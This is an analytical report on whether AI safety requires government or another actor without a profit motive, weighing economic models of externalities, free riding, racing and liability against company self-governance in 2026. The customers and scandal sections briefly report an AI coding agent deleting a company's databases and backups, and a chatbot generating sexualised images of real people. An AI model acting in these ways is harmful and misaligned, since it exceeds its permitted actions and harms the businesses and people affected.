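# Does AI safety need an actor without a profit motive? Government, companies and the limits of self-governance

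## What the argument claims, and the terms it uses

AI safety is the effort to stop artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behavior their makers did not intend. Private companies build the most capable systems and do much of the work of making them safe. They answer to investors who expect a return, and safety work takes money and time. Some people conclude that government, which has no investors, must play a central part. For example, Tom Wheeler writes in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* of the need to make AI laboratories' decisions serve the public interest. Others reply that companies can govern themselves, that a nonprofit or a university could do the job as well, or that governments have harmful motives of their own.

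### Companies, safety research and safety frameworks

A frontier company is a firm that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Training a model means using very large amounts of data and computing power to give it its abilities. "General-purpose" means the same model can write software, summarise a contract and answer a question about chemistry, so its makers cannot list in advance everything people will do with it.

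Safety research is technical work meant to make AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accident. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlines what it involves in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He writes that the danger of someone using a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. The danger of losing control of a model, he writes, depends on how carefully the company trains it, how well researchers can look inside it, and whether the company is willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. Holding a model back is a business decision rather than research, and much of the dispute is about who should make it.

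BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Mandatory Safety Tests Needed for AI Models* (2024) reports that the US and UK AI Safety Institutes tested Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet that year for cybersecurity and biological capabilities, among others, and released the results. The two are state AI institutes, meaning government bodies that test AI models and study their risks. Such tests measure how much a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a dangerous pathogen. Testers give the model tasks of that sort and score its attempts, and a high score is a reason for stronger safeguards. The institutes tested by consent, since Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to submit their models.

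Companies also set out in advance how they will respond to such results in a safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI assesses whether a new capability could lead to severe harm, then assigns it to a category that determines how the company handles it. The *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company deals with lesser harms by other means.

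OpenAI wrote that threshold itself and decides whether a model has reached it. This is self-governance, which in this report means rules, tests and limits that companies set for themselves, alone or together, without being legally required to. The line between self-governance and legal compliance can be unclear. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy a California law, SB 53, and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. Only the Responsible Scaling Policy is self-governance by this definition.

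In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who had no part in deciding it. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the harm to patients is an externality, because they neither built nor bought the model. A public good is something that many people can use at once and that is hard to withhold from those who don't pay. Published safety findings are an example, because once a company has described a better way to detect that a model is misbehaving, every rival can use it for free. A profit-free actor is a body whose controllers cannot take its surplus as income, such as a government, a nonprofit or a public university. This definition is deliberately narrow and leaves open what else the controllers may want.

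### The five premises

With those terms in hand, the argument can be set out in steps.

1. The profit motive makes companies do too little safety work, or the wrong kind.
2. Companies' self-governance does not correct this.
3. Government lacks the profit motive.
4. No other profit-free actor can do the job.
5. Government is able and willing to do it.

Therefore government must play a central part in AI safety.

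The argument reaches its conclusion only if all five premises hold, as we can see by supposing each in turn to be false. If profit does not distort safety work, government has no distortion to correct. If profit does distort it but the companies' own rules correct the distortion, government is not needed. If government itself worked for profit, for example because it owned large stakes in the companies and relied on the dividends, its involvement would introduce the same distortion. If a nonprofit or a university could do the job, the argument would show only that *some* actor without a profit motive must take part. And if government cannot or will not do the work, saying that it must will not get the work done.

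Of the five claims, the claim that government lacks the profit motive is probably the easiest to grant, but it does little to show that government would protect AI safety well. A passer-by has no financial interest in whether a surgeon operates, but nobody concludes that the passer-by should decide. A government could have no profit motive and still be a poor guardian of AI safety if none of its staff understood the models and its leaders thought faster progress was always better.

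Ability and willingness also vary between governments. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the budget of the American government's AI institute, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, at about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Budget size is only a crude measure of ability, and a legislature could change it. President Trump wrote in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. By November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was calling for an international agreement on keeping AI under human control. Anyone who says that "government" is able and willing therefore has to specify which government.

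The premise about profit contains two complaints that call for different remedies. A company that does too little safety work might do more if somebody else paid for it. More money would not help a company that is working on the wrong problems, unless the funder had a say in what it studied. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives, can make AI's risks more acute. OpenAI, quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, wants shared safety standards so that more cautious developers do not end up at a competitive disadvantage. Both describe competition between firms, which is not quite the same as greed inside one of them. A nonprofit that trained frontier models in the same race might face some of the same pressure.

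Amodei's writing supports both sides of the debate over self-governance. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's good practices because recruits and customers reward them. But *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes a passage in which he writes that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution", since one company's defection is enough to put the public at risk. The word "complete" matters because self-governance could do a great deal of good and still leave enough of the problem unsolved for the argument to hold.

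If one of the premises is false, this argument fails, but its conclusion may still hold on other grounds, most obviously democratic legitimacy. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham says that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". Fortune reports that when a television interviewer asked Amodei in November 2025 who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, he answered that no one had. Someone who cares chiefly about democratic legitimacy would want government involved even if every company were perfectly careful. That is a serious argument, but it is separate from this one because it does not depend on how profit affects safety research.

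### Five things a "central part" can mean

The conclusion is also vaguer than it looks. Government could take any of five roles, and they have little in common beyond the word.

- **Paying for research.** Government gives grants or contracts to people who work elsewhere: in universities, in nonprofits, or in the companies themselves.
- **Doing research.** Government employs the scientists and chooses their problems, as a state AI institute does when it studies risks with its own staff.
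- **Testing models.** Government examines particular models, as the American and British institutes did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For this it needs access, which a company can grant or a law can compel.
- **Making and enforcing rules.** Government requires companies to do certain things and penalises those that do not. Writing the rule may be the easier half. Thezvi supports mandatory risk reports but does not know how to specify one that a company could not game if it chose to.
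- **Building the models.** A public laboratory trains frontier models itself, in place of the companies or in competition with them.

The premises are stronger for some roles than for others. The claim that only government, among actors without a profit motive, can fill the role is close to true by definition for rules, because a nonprofit can publish a standard but cannot fine a company or forbid a release. The claim looks much weaker for funding, since a charitable foundation can also pay for research. Testing falls somewhere in between, and Amodei's own proposals would let government license outside organisations to do it.

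Government also needs different capabilities for each role. To pay for research, it needs money and people who can tell a good proposal from a bad one. To build frontier models, it would need the engineers, chips and data centres that the companies now have, and unlike a funder or tester, it would have a stake in the success of its own product. So a person can consistently think that government should make the rules but not build models. Evidence about one role also does not apply to another. A good record in testing models would not show that the state could run a laboratory, and we can infer little about how well a state institute tests models from a legislature's failure to pass a law.

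### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

On 30 November 2026, several leaders of frontier AI companies publicly asked for limits on their own work. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) collects their statements, which differ more than the headlines suggested.

Amodei went furthest, asking for legislation, including a government power to block the training or release of a model, and writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". He did so two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading publicly, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

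Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) describes their two principles as a basis for shared industry standards. It adds that OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost". OpenAI had asked for binding rules more directly that month, saying it wanted to work with Congress on mandatory national safety regulation.

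Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed Burnham's call for a global pact on human control of AI and said he looked forward to working with governments. He was supporting public action, though not any particular law. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads AI at Microsoft, said in an interview that week that there was "no path forward without regulation".

Burnham had made his call that day before a parliamentary committee, citing a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, in The Straits Times, reports that the institute was highly uncertain but believed AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them. The institute also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. If that is right, nobody yet has a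 finished method that a law could require companies to adopt, so whoever takes on the job will have to do research as well as enforce rules.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", a charge that it would favour large companies over small ones. Others thought the plan was too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

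In September, when Amodei published his first essay, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as a test of the federal government's "willingness and ability" to act. Eleven weeks later, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but one of the academics Stanton interviewed expects the Trump administration to veto any bill that passes.

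The White House has so far relied on voluntary commitments. In September it signed an accord in which leading technology companies agreed to police themselves. On 3 December officials met the signatories, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, to set deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The government convened the meeting and announced the deadlines, but no law compels the companies to meet them, so the accord is still self-governance.

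## Why competing companies would spend too little on safety

People who accept the first premise, that profit distorts companies' safety work, argue that even a conscientious executive in a competitive market will spend less on safety than the public would want. They do not usually think that AI executives are indifferent to disaster.

### What the critics argue

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley (2024), in *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board*, draw on their time on that board, which McCauley joined in 2018 and Toner in 2021. Both were cautiously optimistic that OpenAI's approach could be a model for others. OpenAI began as a nonprofit to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is generally smarter than people, would benefit all of humanity. It later created a for-profit subsidiary to raise capital, but the nonprofit stayed in charge to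 keep the company to that mission. Toner and McCauley think that if any company could have governed itself, OpenAI could have, and that it failed. They conclude that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", and they want governments to start regulating.

Their testimony concerns one company, and they are not neutral witnesses, since they left after the board tried and failed to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Still, OpenAI had more protection against commercial pressure than an ordinary company, whose board answers to shareholders. If its board could not resist that pressure, we should expect less resistance from companies without such a board. We can't tell from this case how much safety work went undone as a result.

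In Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, legal scholar Simon Chesterman argues that the actors with the most power to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so, while those with the most interest have the least power. He attributes this partly to research moving from universities to companies. In 2014, academic institutions released most machine-learning models. By 2022, companies released all but three of the dozens of significant models tracked by Stanford's AI index. When Chesterman wrote, about 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry, compared with about 20% two decades earlier.

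Chesterman thinks this has had two consequences. First, companies turn research into products faster while shrinking or sidelining their safety teams, so the public ends up testing the products. Second, researchers have more reason to work on whatever is profitable. His figures stop in 2022, and they measure where research happens, not how careful it is.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, and Bill Baer, a former assistant attorney general for antitrust, discuss the record of earlier technology companies in Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026). They write that the exploitation of privacy, the spread of misinformation and the concentration of market power "were not accidents of technology", and that firms chose to push the risks and costs of their decisions onto society and keep the savings as profit. They expect similar strategies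 in AI, since many of the firms are the same. That fits Google and Meta better than OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not part of that history but now face much the same incentive.

Wheeler also gives an example of how the incentive could affect the kind of work companies do. At the G7 summit in June 2026, AI executives proposed a common body to set standards. In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), he accepts that the companies were legitimately worried that every country would write different rules, but points out that industry standards typically settle how a technology works and seldom deal with its effects on the people who depend on it. A company could therefore put real effort into standards and still neglect those effects, which matter most to everyone else.

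### Harm that falls on other people

Wheeler and Baer are describing an externality, and a small calculation shows how much difference one can make.

Suppose a company is about to release a model that could cause a disaster. It can spend an amount x on safety first, and the more it spends, the lower the chance of disaster, p(x):

p(x) = p0 · e^(−x/k)

In this formula, p0 is the chance of disaster if the company spends nothing on safety. Each additional k dollars of spending removes about 63% of the remaining risk, so a larger k means safety is more expensive. The disaster would cause H dollars of harm. The company would bear only a share of that harm, λ (lambda), through lawsuits, lost customers and a fall in its own value, and other people would bear the rest.

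Suppose p0 is 1%, H is $1 trillion, k is $100 million and λ is 5%. These numbers are illustrative, and the example is meant to show how the company's choice differs from society's.

Society wants the lowest total of safety spending and expected harm, x + H·p(x). It should keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm, which happens at:

x = k · ln(p0·H/k) = $100 million × ln(100) ≈ $461 million

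The company counts only its own losses, so it wants the lowest value of x + λ·H·p(x). It stops at:

x = k · ln(λ·p0·H/k) = $100 million × ln(5) ≈ $161 million

Cutting safety spending from $461 million to $161 million saves the company $300 million but raises the chance of disaster from 0.01% to 0.2%. The expected harm to everyone else rises by about $1.8 billion.

The company in this example spends $161 million on safety and removes four-fifths of the original risk. It isn't reckless, and it probably has a serious safety team. It stops at $161 million because another dollar spent on safety would save it less than a dollar.

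The result depends heavily on λ:

| Share of the harm the company bears (λ) | What the company spends | Remaining chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | nothing | 1% |
| 5% | $161 million | 0.2% |
| 20% | $300 million | 0.05% |
| 50% | $391 million | 0.02% |
| 100% | $461 million | 0.01% |

Companies underspend most on preventing the largest disasters, the ones people worry about most, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. If the company in this example is worth $50 billion, it bears 5% of a $1 trillion disaster but only 0.5% of a $10 trillion disaster. It loses $50 billion in both cases, so it spends the same $161 million on safety, while the amount society would want it to spend rises from $461 million to about $691 million.

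The most valuable companies have far more than $50 billion to lose, which raises λ. Stricter liability would also raise λ. Lina Khan argues in *Slippery slop* that product liability and negligence law already apply to AI companies.

The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". The example above partly supports him, since society's best choice still leaves a 0.01% chance of disaster, and removing that risk would cost more than it is worth. Who should decide how much risk to accept is a harder question. The columnist doubts that we can safely leave the decision to people in Altman's position, and in the example, a company that decides for itself accepts twenty times as much risk as is best for society.

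A company that cares only about profit counts only the losses it will have to pay for. Someone who gave a stranger's loss the same weight as their own would act as if λ were 100%, whatever a court might make them pay. A different motive could therefore close the gap in principle, but only if it included concern for strangers.

### Findings that rivals can use

Even a company that bore all the harm its own models caused would have too little reason to pay for research that makes other companies' models safer.

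Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues explain in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* why markets may provide too little safety. A company pays the full cost of a safety measure but cannot capture all the benefit. Each company can also wait for others to pay and then use what they learn, which economists call free riding. The economist Kenneth Arrow similarly argued in 1962 that a market economy will invest too little in research in general, because inventors capture only part of what their discoveries are worth.

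Suppose a reliable way of detecting when a model is deceiving its users would cost $50 million to develop and be worth $20 million to each of five frontier companies. It would be worth developing, because the companies would gain $100 million in total. But a company that paid for it alone would lose $30 million, while each of its four rivals would gain $20 million. If all five split the cost equally, each would come out ahead, but each would do better still if the other four paid for it.

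The company could instead keep the method secret. Economists would then call the method a club good, because many people can use it at once but its owner can withhold it. The company would keep its advantage, but its rivals' models would remain less safe, and the people those models harmed would bear much of the loss.

Companies are especially tempted to keep safety work secret because safety and capability overlap. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some important safety measures may also make AI more capable, so a company that publishes its safety work may help its rivals build better products. The overlap also gives companies a reason to do some of this research themselves, since a model that follows instructions more reliably is easier to sell. The public-good argument is therefore stronger for some research topics than for others.

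It is also weaker in a concentrated industry. Blomquist and colleagues discuss what the economist Mancur Olson called a privileged group, an actor that gains so much from a public good that it will provide the good even without help. They apply the idea to powerful states, but it could also apply to a company. If the detection method were worth $60 million to the largest of the five companies, that company would pay for it alone. It would still turn down a project that cost $70 million, even if the project were worth $140 million to the five companies together.

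The free-rider problem depends less on profit than the externality does. Blomquist and colleagues say that nations and research institutions may free-ride too. A national government would have a better reason to pay for safety than any one company, because its citizens use the products of all five companies. But people in other countries would still get much of the benefit, and their governments could wait for the first government to act.

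### Racing to be first

Safety work takes time as well as money, and a company that thinks a rival is about to overtake it has a strong reason not to delay. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of such a race. The paper was written well before today's frontier companies took their present form, and it refers to the competitors as teams.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu). Each then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

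The parameter μ measures how much capability matters relative to risk-taking. When μ is large, the teams differ so much in ability that skimping on safety rarely changes who wins. When μ is small, a team that skimps on safety can easily overtake a more capable one.

The teams may also care who wins. Each gives a value of 1 to its own success, 0 to a disaster, and 1 − e to another team's success, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who builds the AI, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

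Consider the case where no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e to it, so it gains ε·s·e/μ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when:

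s = μ/(n·e), or 1 if that figure is greater than 1

At this point no team can do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Having more teams makes the result worse because each team is less likely to win, so it has less to fear from winning carelessly but as much to gain from cutting corners as before.

With μ set at 1, the formula gives these results:

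| Enmity (e) | Safety with two teams | Chance of disaster | Safety with five teams | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 1 | 0% |

If μ is 2 and enmity is 1, two teams take full precautions, while five teams choose a safety level of 0.4.

The direction of each effect is more believable than its size, so we shouldn't read these percentages as forecasts. In the model, the race happens once and has a single winner, and the teams have no customers, courts or regulators to worry about. The model also assumes that safety precautions always slow a team down, which isn't true of every precaution.

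Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams, μ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, there was no risk when neither team knew even its own capability. If each team learns only its own, their formulas give about a 56% chance of disaster. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the chance is about 42%. A team has a reason to take risks if it knows it is weak, or if it is leading and knows a rival is close behind. AI companies now publish test scores when they release models, so they know a good deal about one another, and the case of complete ignorance is probably too optimistic for their race.

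Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, agreeing on more safety than each team would choose alone, and reducing enmity by building trust or sharing technology. None of these requires anybody to give up profit, because enmity measures rivalry, whatever its cause. Profit can cause rivalry. If the winner takes the whole market, a company that cares only about its earnings gets nothing when a rival succeeds, just as it gets nothing after a disaster, so its enmity is 1. But a nonprofit that believed its rival would misuse the technology could also have an enmity of 1, as could a state racing another state. And companies that expected to share the market would have less reason to take risks.

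Critics of the industry often cite several of these causes together. Gabriela Ramos, in *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong*, blames the "race to the bottom" on competition among technology companies, investments that have not yet paid off, and China's progress in AI. The first two have a lot to do with profit, but the third would remain even if every American frontier company became a nonprofit. The race model is therefore a good argument that competitors do too little safety work, but a weaker argument that profit is the reason.

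### How much society should spend

Even if companies spend too little on safety, we need some idea of how much would be enough. The Stanford economist Charles Jones estimates this in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), where "existential risk" means human extinction.

Jones starts from the value that American government agencies place on preventing one death, about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). For comparison, he notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in lost economic activity during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

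Jones's main calculation assumes a 1% chance of extinction at the end of a ten-year period. It also assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The calculation gives no weight to future generations. On these assumptions, Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade.

The best amount to spend changes a good deal when Jones changes one assumption at a time. It is 8.3% of GDP if the risk of extinction is 0.5%, and 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, but it rises to 29.5% if future people are given modest weight. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different combinations of assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. He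 concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios he considered.

The 15.8% figure looks too high on Jones's own assumptions. Spending that share of $85,000 every year for ten years comes to about $134,000 per person. This spending lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million. Jones seems to have compared the benefit of ten years of spending with the cost of one year. The simulations use the same equation, so their average may also be too high.

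A simpler test avoids this problem. One percent of American GDP is about $850 per person. Spending that much on safety for a year is worthwhile if it lowers everyone's chance of dying by 0.0085 percentage points, or roughly one in 12,000. We do not know whether any safety programme of that size could do this, and it might be hard to find enough qualified people to hire.

Actual spending on AI safety is hard to add up because much of it happens inside companies, where safety work mixes with product development. Public budgets are easier to compare. The American government's AI institute receives $10 million a year, while 1% of American GDP is about $290 billion, or 29,000 times as much. Chesterman notes that the US government allocated $1.5 billion to all non-defence academic research on AI in 2021. Even if all of it had gone to safety, it would have been less than a hundredth of 1% of GDP.

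At such low levels, additional spending does not have to achieve much to be worthwhile. Doubling the American institute's budget would cost about three cents per American. If a life is valued at $10 million, that would be a good use of money if it lowered the risk of extinction by three in a billion. So the case for spending more than governments do now is much stronger than the case for any particular share of GDP. *Longtermism's Limited Role*, by Shulman and Thornley, similarly argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes in general, even without any special concern for the distant future.

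Jones's estimate would be the same if every AI company were a charity, because it does not depend on why spending is low. But he thinks that AI companies' actions have "huge externalities" and that without intervention the result is almost certainly inefficient. He asks whether governments should tax specialised AI chips to fund safety research.

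## Why companies might govern themselves well enough

In the example of the company with $50 billion to lose, safety spending depended on how much of a disaster's cost the company expected to bear. People who trust companies to govern themselves think this share is larger than critics assume, because a company that makes unsafe AI can lose customers, employees and money well before any disaster. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, expressed this view in September 2026, telling reporters that companies can regulate their own pace as much as they want, according to the South Korean newspaper The Dong-A Ilbo. "You don't need some adult to tell you to do that," he said. He expected companies to slow down if they thought they were losing the public's trust.

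Nvidia sells frontier companies the chips they use to train models, so Huang has an interest in keeping regulators away. He could still be right, depending on how hard customers, employees, the press, the courts and rival companies push a company towards safety, and on which harms they push it to prevent.

### Customers

A business that uses AI to run its payroll or write its software wants a model that follows instructions. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) recounts Amodei's argument that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that the world needs the same qualities to avoid disaster. A model that is hard to control can harm the business using it. In April 2026 a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software by itself, deleted the databases and backups of a company called PocketOS. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the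 Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) reports that this took nine seconds. A developer whose agents did this often would soon lose its customers.

But customers mostly pay to avoid harm to themselves. A hospital will pay more for a model that never misreads its records, but it gains little from one that refuses to help a stranger design a pathogen. Customers also cannot reward safety unless they can observe it, and a model that behaves dangerously once a year looks safe to almost everyone who uses it.

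### Recruits and the Race to the Top

Amodei's "Race to the Top" relies on employees as well as customers. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei writes that he founded Anthropic on the theory that one careful company could make the whole industry more careful. Rivals can adopt the safety techniques it publishes. Its responsible practices attract talented people, which encourages other companies to match those practices. Its public risk analyses help society oversee the industry. He stresses that this is different from hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

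His main example is recruitment. Anthropic has hired thousands of people, and he says many joined because of some responsible practice, X. When such a candidate accepts, he asks them to "please tell the companies you turned down that you chose Anthropic because of X". He writes that once a few candidates do this, rival employers nearly always start to take X more seriously. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because nobody directs it.

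A frontier company has good reason to listen to recruits. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees and more than $6.6 million in annual revenue per employee, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. A company that earns that much per employee should be willing to spend a lot to attract good ones.

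Still, Amodei gives no figures and does not name the practices. Thezvi likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates mention X to seem a good fit at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of how much recruits care. Recruits can also respond only to practices they have heard of, so a company might win them over with a well-publicised policy and put little effort into carrying it out.

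Amodei also admits that the Race to the Top works best for the leading company, which can pull the others upward more strongly, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams cut corners when they have a close rival, and a company that stays near the front to set an example is a close rival to the others there. Thezvi thinks this is a bad trade, since Anthropic draws its competitors into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top, and he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. Amodei believes his company's record supports the strategy, and says it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. It is hard to say who is right about the overall effect, because we cannot observe an AI industry without Anthropic.

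### Scandal, and safety as a business

Fear of scandal can protect people who are neither customers nor employees, but only if the public finds out what happened and who caused it. Companies have some control over both. The Dong-A Ilbo's columnist, replying to Huang, cites a Reuters report on outside researchers who investigated a hacking incident at OpenAI. The researchers found gaps in the material they first received and did not get all the relevant records until their final visit. The columnist also doubts that founders can slow down whenever they choose, because companies rely more on outside investors as they grow, and those investors worry about share prices.

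Some people would go further than Huang and turn safety into a for-profit business. They argue that lawsuits, fines and nervous investors change companies' behaviour more than ethics does. A firm selling safety products would also learn quickly from customers whether its products were useful, while a charity depends on a few donors and may hear little from them between grants. Their example is cybersecurity, where firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks grew large by preventing break-ins as these became more expensive.

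The comparison is only partly convincing. A company that buys cybersecurity is protecting itself, but a frontier company that bought protection against biological misuse would mainly be protecting other people. It would need another reason to buy, such as a law or the threat of a lawsuit.

Companies have also tended to respond to harm after it happens. In early 2026, xAI restricted the image generator in its chatbot Grok after it had produced more than a million sexualised images of real people and California's attorney general had opened an investigation. Character.AI announced new safety features after families sued it over their teenagers' suicides. A company can learn from its mistakes this way if each one is small compared with the harm still to come, but this is a poor way to prevent a disaster that would kill thousands of people the first time it happened.

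### Liability

Courts can make a company pay for harm to strangers, which gives it a financial reason to prevent that harm. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains why this works less well for very large harms. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of damage can pay only $30,000, so they have no more financial reason to avoid that accident than one that causes $30,000 of damage. Lawyers call a person or company that cannot pay in full "judgment proof".

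Shavell concludes that a company may take on an activity that is too dangerous to be worthwhile, as when an electric utility with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. He also concludes that the utility may spend too little on running the plant safely.

He also found that the problem is less severe under some legal rules than others. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take "due care".

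The earlier example of a company with $50 billion to lose and a possible $1 trillion disaster shows the difference. Suppose the courts set due care at $461 million of safety spending, the best amount for society. The company can spend that much and be free of liability, or it can spend $161 million and accept a 0.2% chance of losing $50 billion, an expected loss of $100 million. Negligence costs it less, $261 million in total, so it chooses to be negligent.

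In this example, a richer company would find due care cheaper once it had about $368 billion to lose, or 37% of the harm. At that point, its safety spending would jump from about $360 million to the full $461 million that due care requires.

This is encouraging for the largest companies. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that investors expected Anthropic to be worth more than $1 trillion. On these assumptions, its shareholders have enough at stake to want the company to take full care against a $1 trillion disaster, though not against a $10 trillion one. Liability can't deter companies from risking extinction, because nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit.

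The victims of a disaster would probably recover much less than $1 trillion, because the company's market value would collapse. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, according to thezvi. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

A negligence rule also requires a court to decide what due care is. With an established technology, judges can look at what careful companies normally do. But Britain's AI Security Institute has doubts about current safety techniques, so a frontier AI company could follow the industry's normal practice and still take an unacceptable risk. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei says AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, but disagrees that liability alone can ensure safety.

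### Insurance

Insurance could compensate victims and would give someone outside the company a financial reason to check its safety. Shavell shows why companies may buy too little insurance. If someone with only $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium goes towards losses they could never have paid themselves.

The effect of insurance on safety depends on whether the insurer can see how careful its customers are. If it can, it will charge careless customers more, which rewards care. If it can't, insurance makes customers less careful, because the insurer will pay for their accidents. Shavell (2005) found in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that the same is true when the law requires companies to be insured.

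In 2026, frontier companies could not buy nearly enough insurance. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times, says that the reinsurer Munich Re sells a policy for errors by AI models with a limit of $50 million. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He has an interest in saying that demand is high, but Anthropic also warned prospective shareholders that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

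Insurers worry that one faulty model could cause thousands of losses at once. An executive at the broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single loss of $400 million, but not 10,000 claims caused by one AI provider's error, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, add that insurers cannot price AI risk without clear rules about who is liable. If so, insurance cannot replace government, because it depends on government to make those rules.

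Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from ordinary business policies. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states by mid-2026. A business whose policy excludes AI has more reason to choose a reliable model, since it will have to pay for any mistakes itself. But according to Aon, more than 90% of AI cover is still "silent", meaning the policy does not mention AI, and an insurer that has not considered a risk will not ask customers to reduce it.

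The AI insurance market may improve. Insurers that do sell AI policies often test the model first to see how often it makes mistakes, which amounts to an outside audit. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* points out that cyber insurance developed similarly, moving from silent cover to exclusions and then to specialised policies. For now, insurers have much more reason to look for errors that could cost them $50 million than for the causes of a catastrophe.

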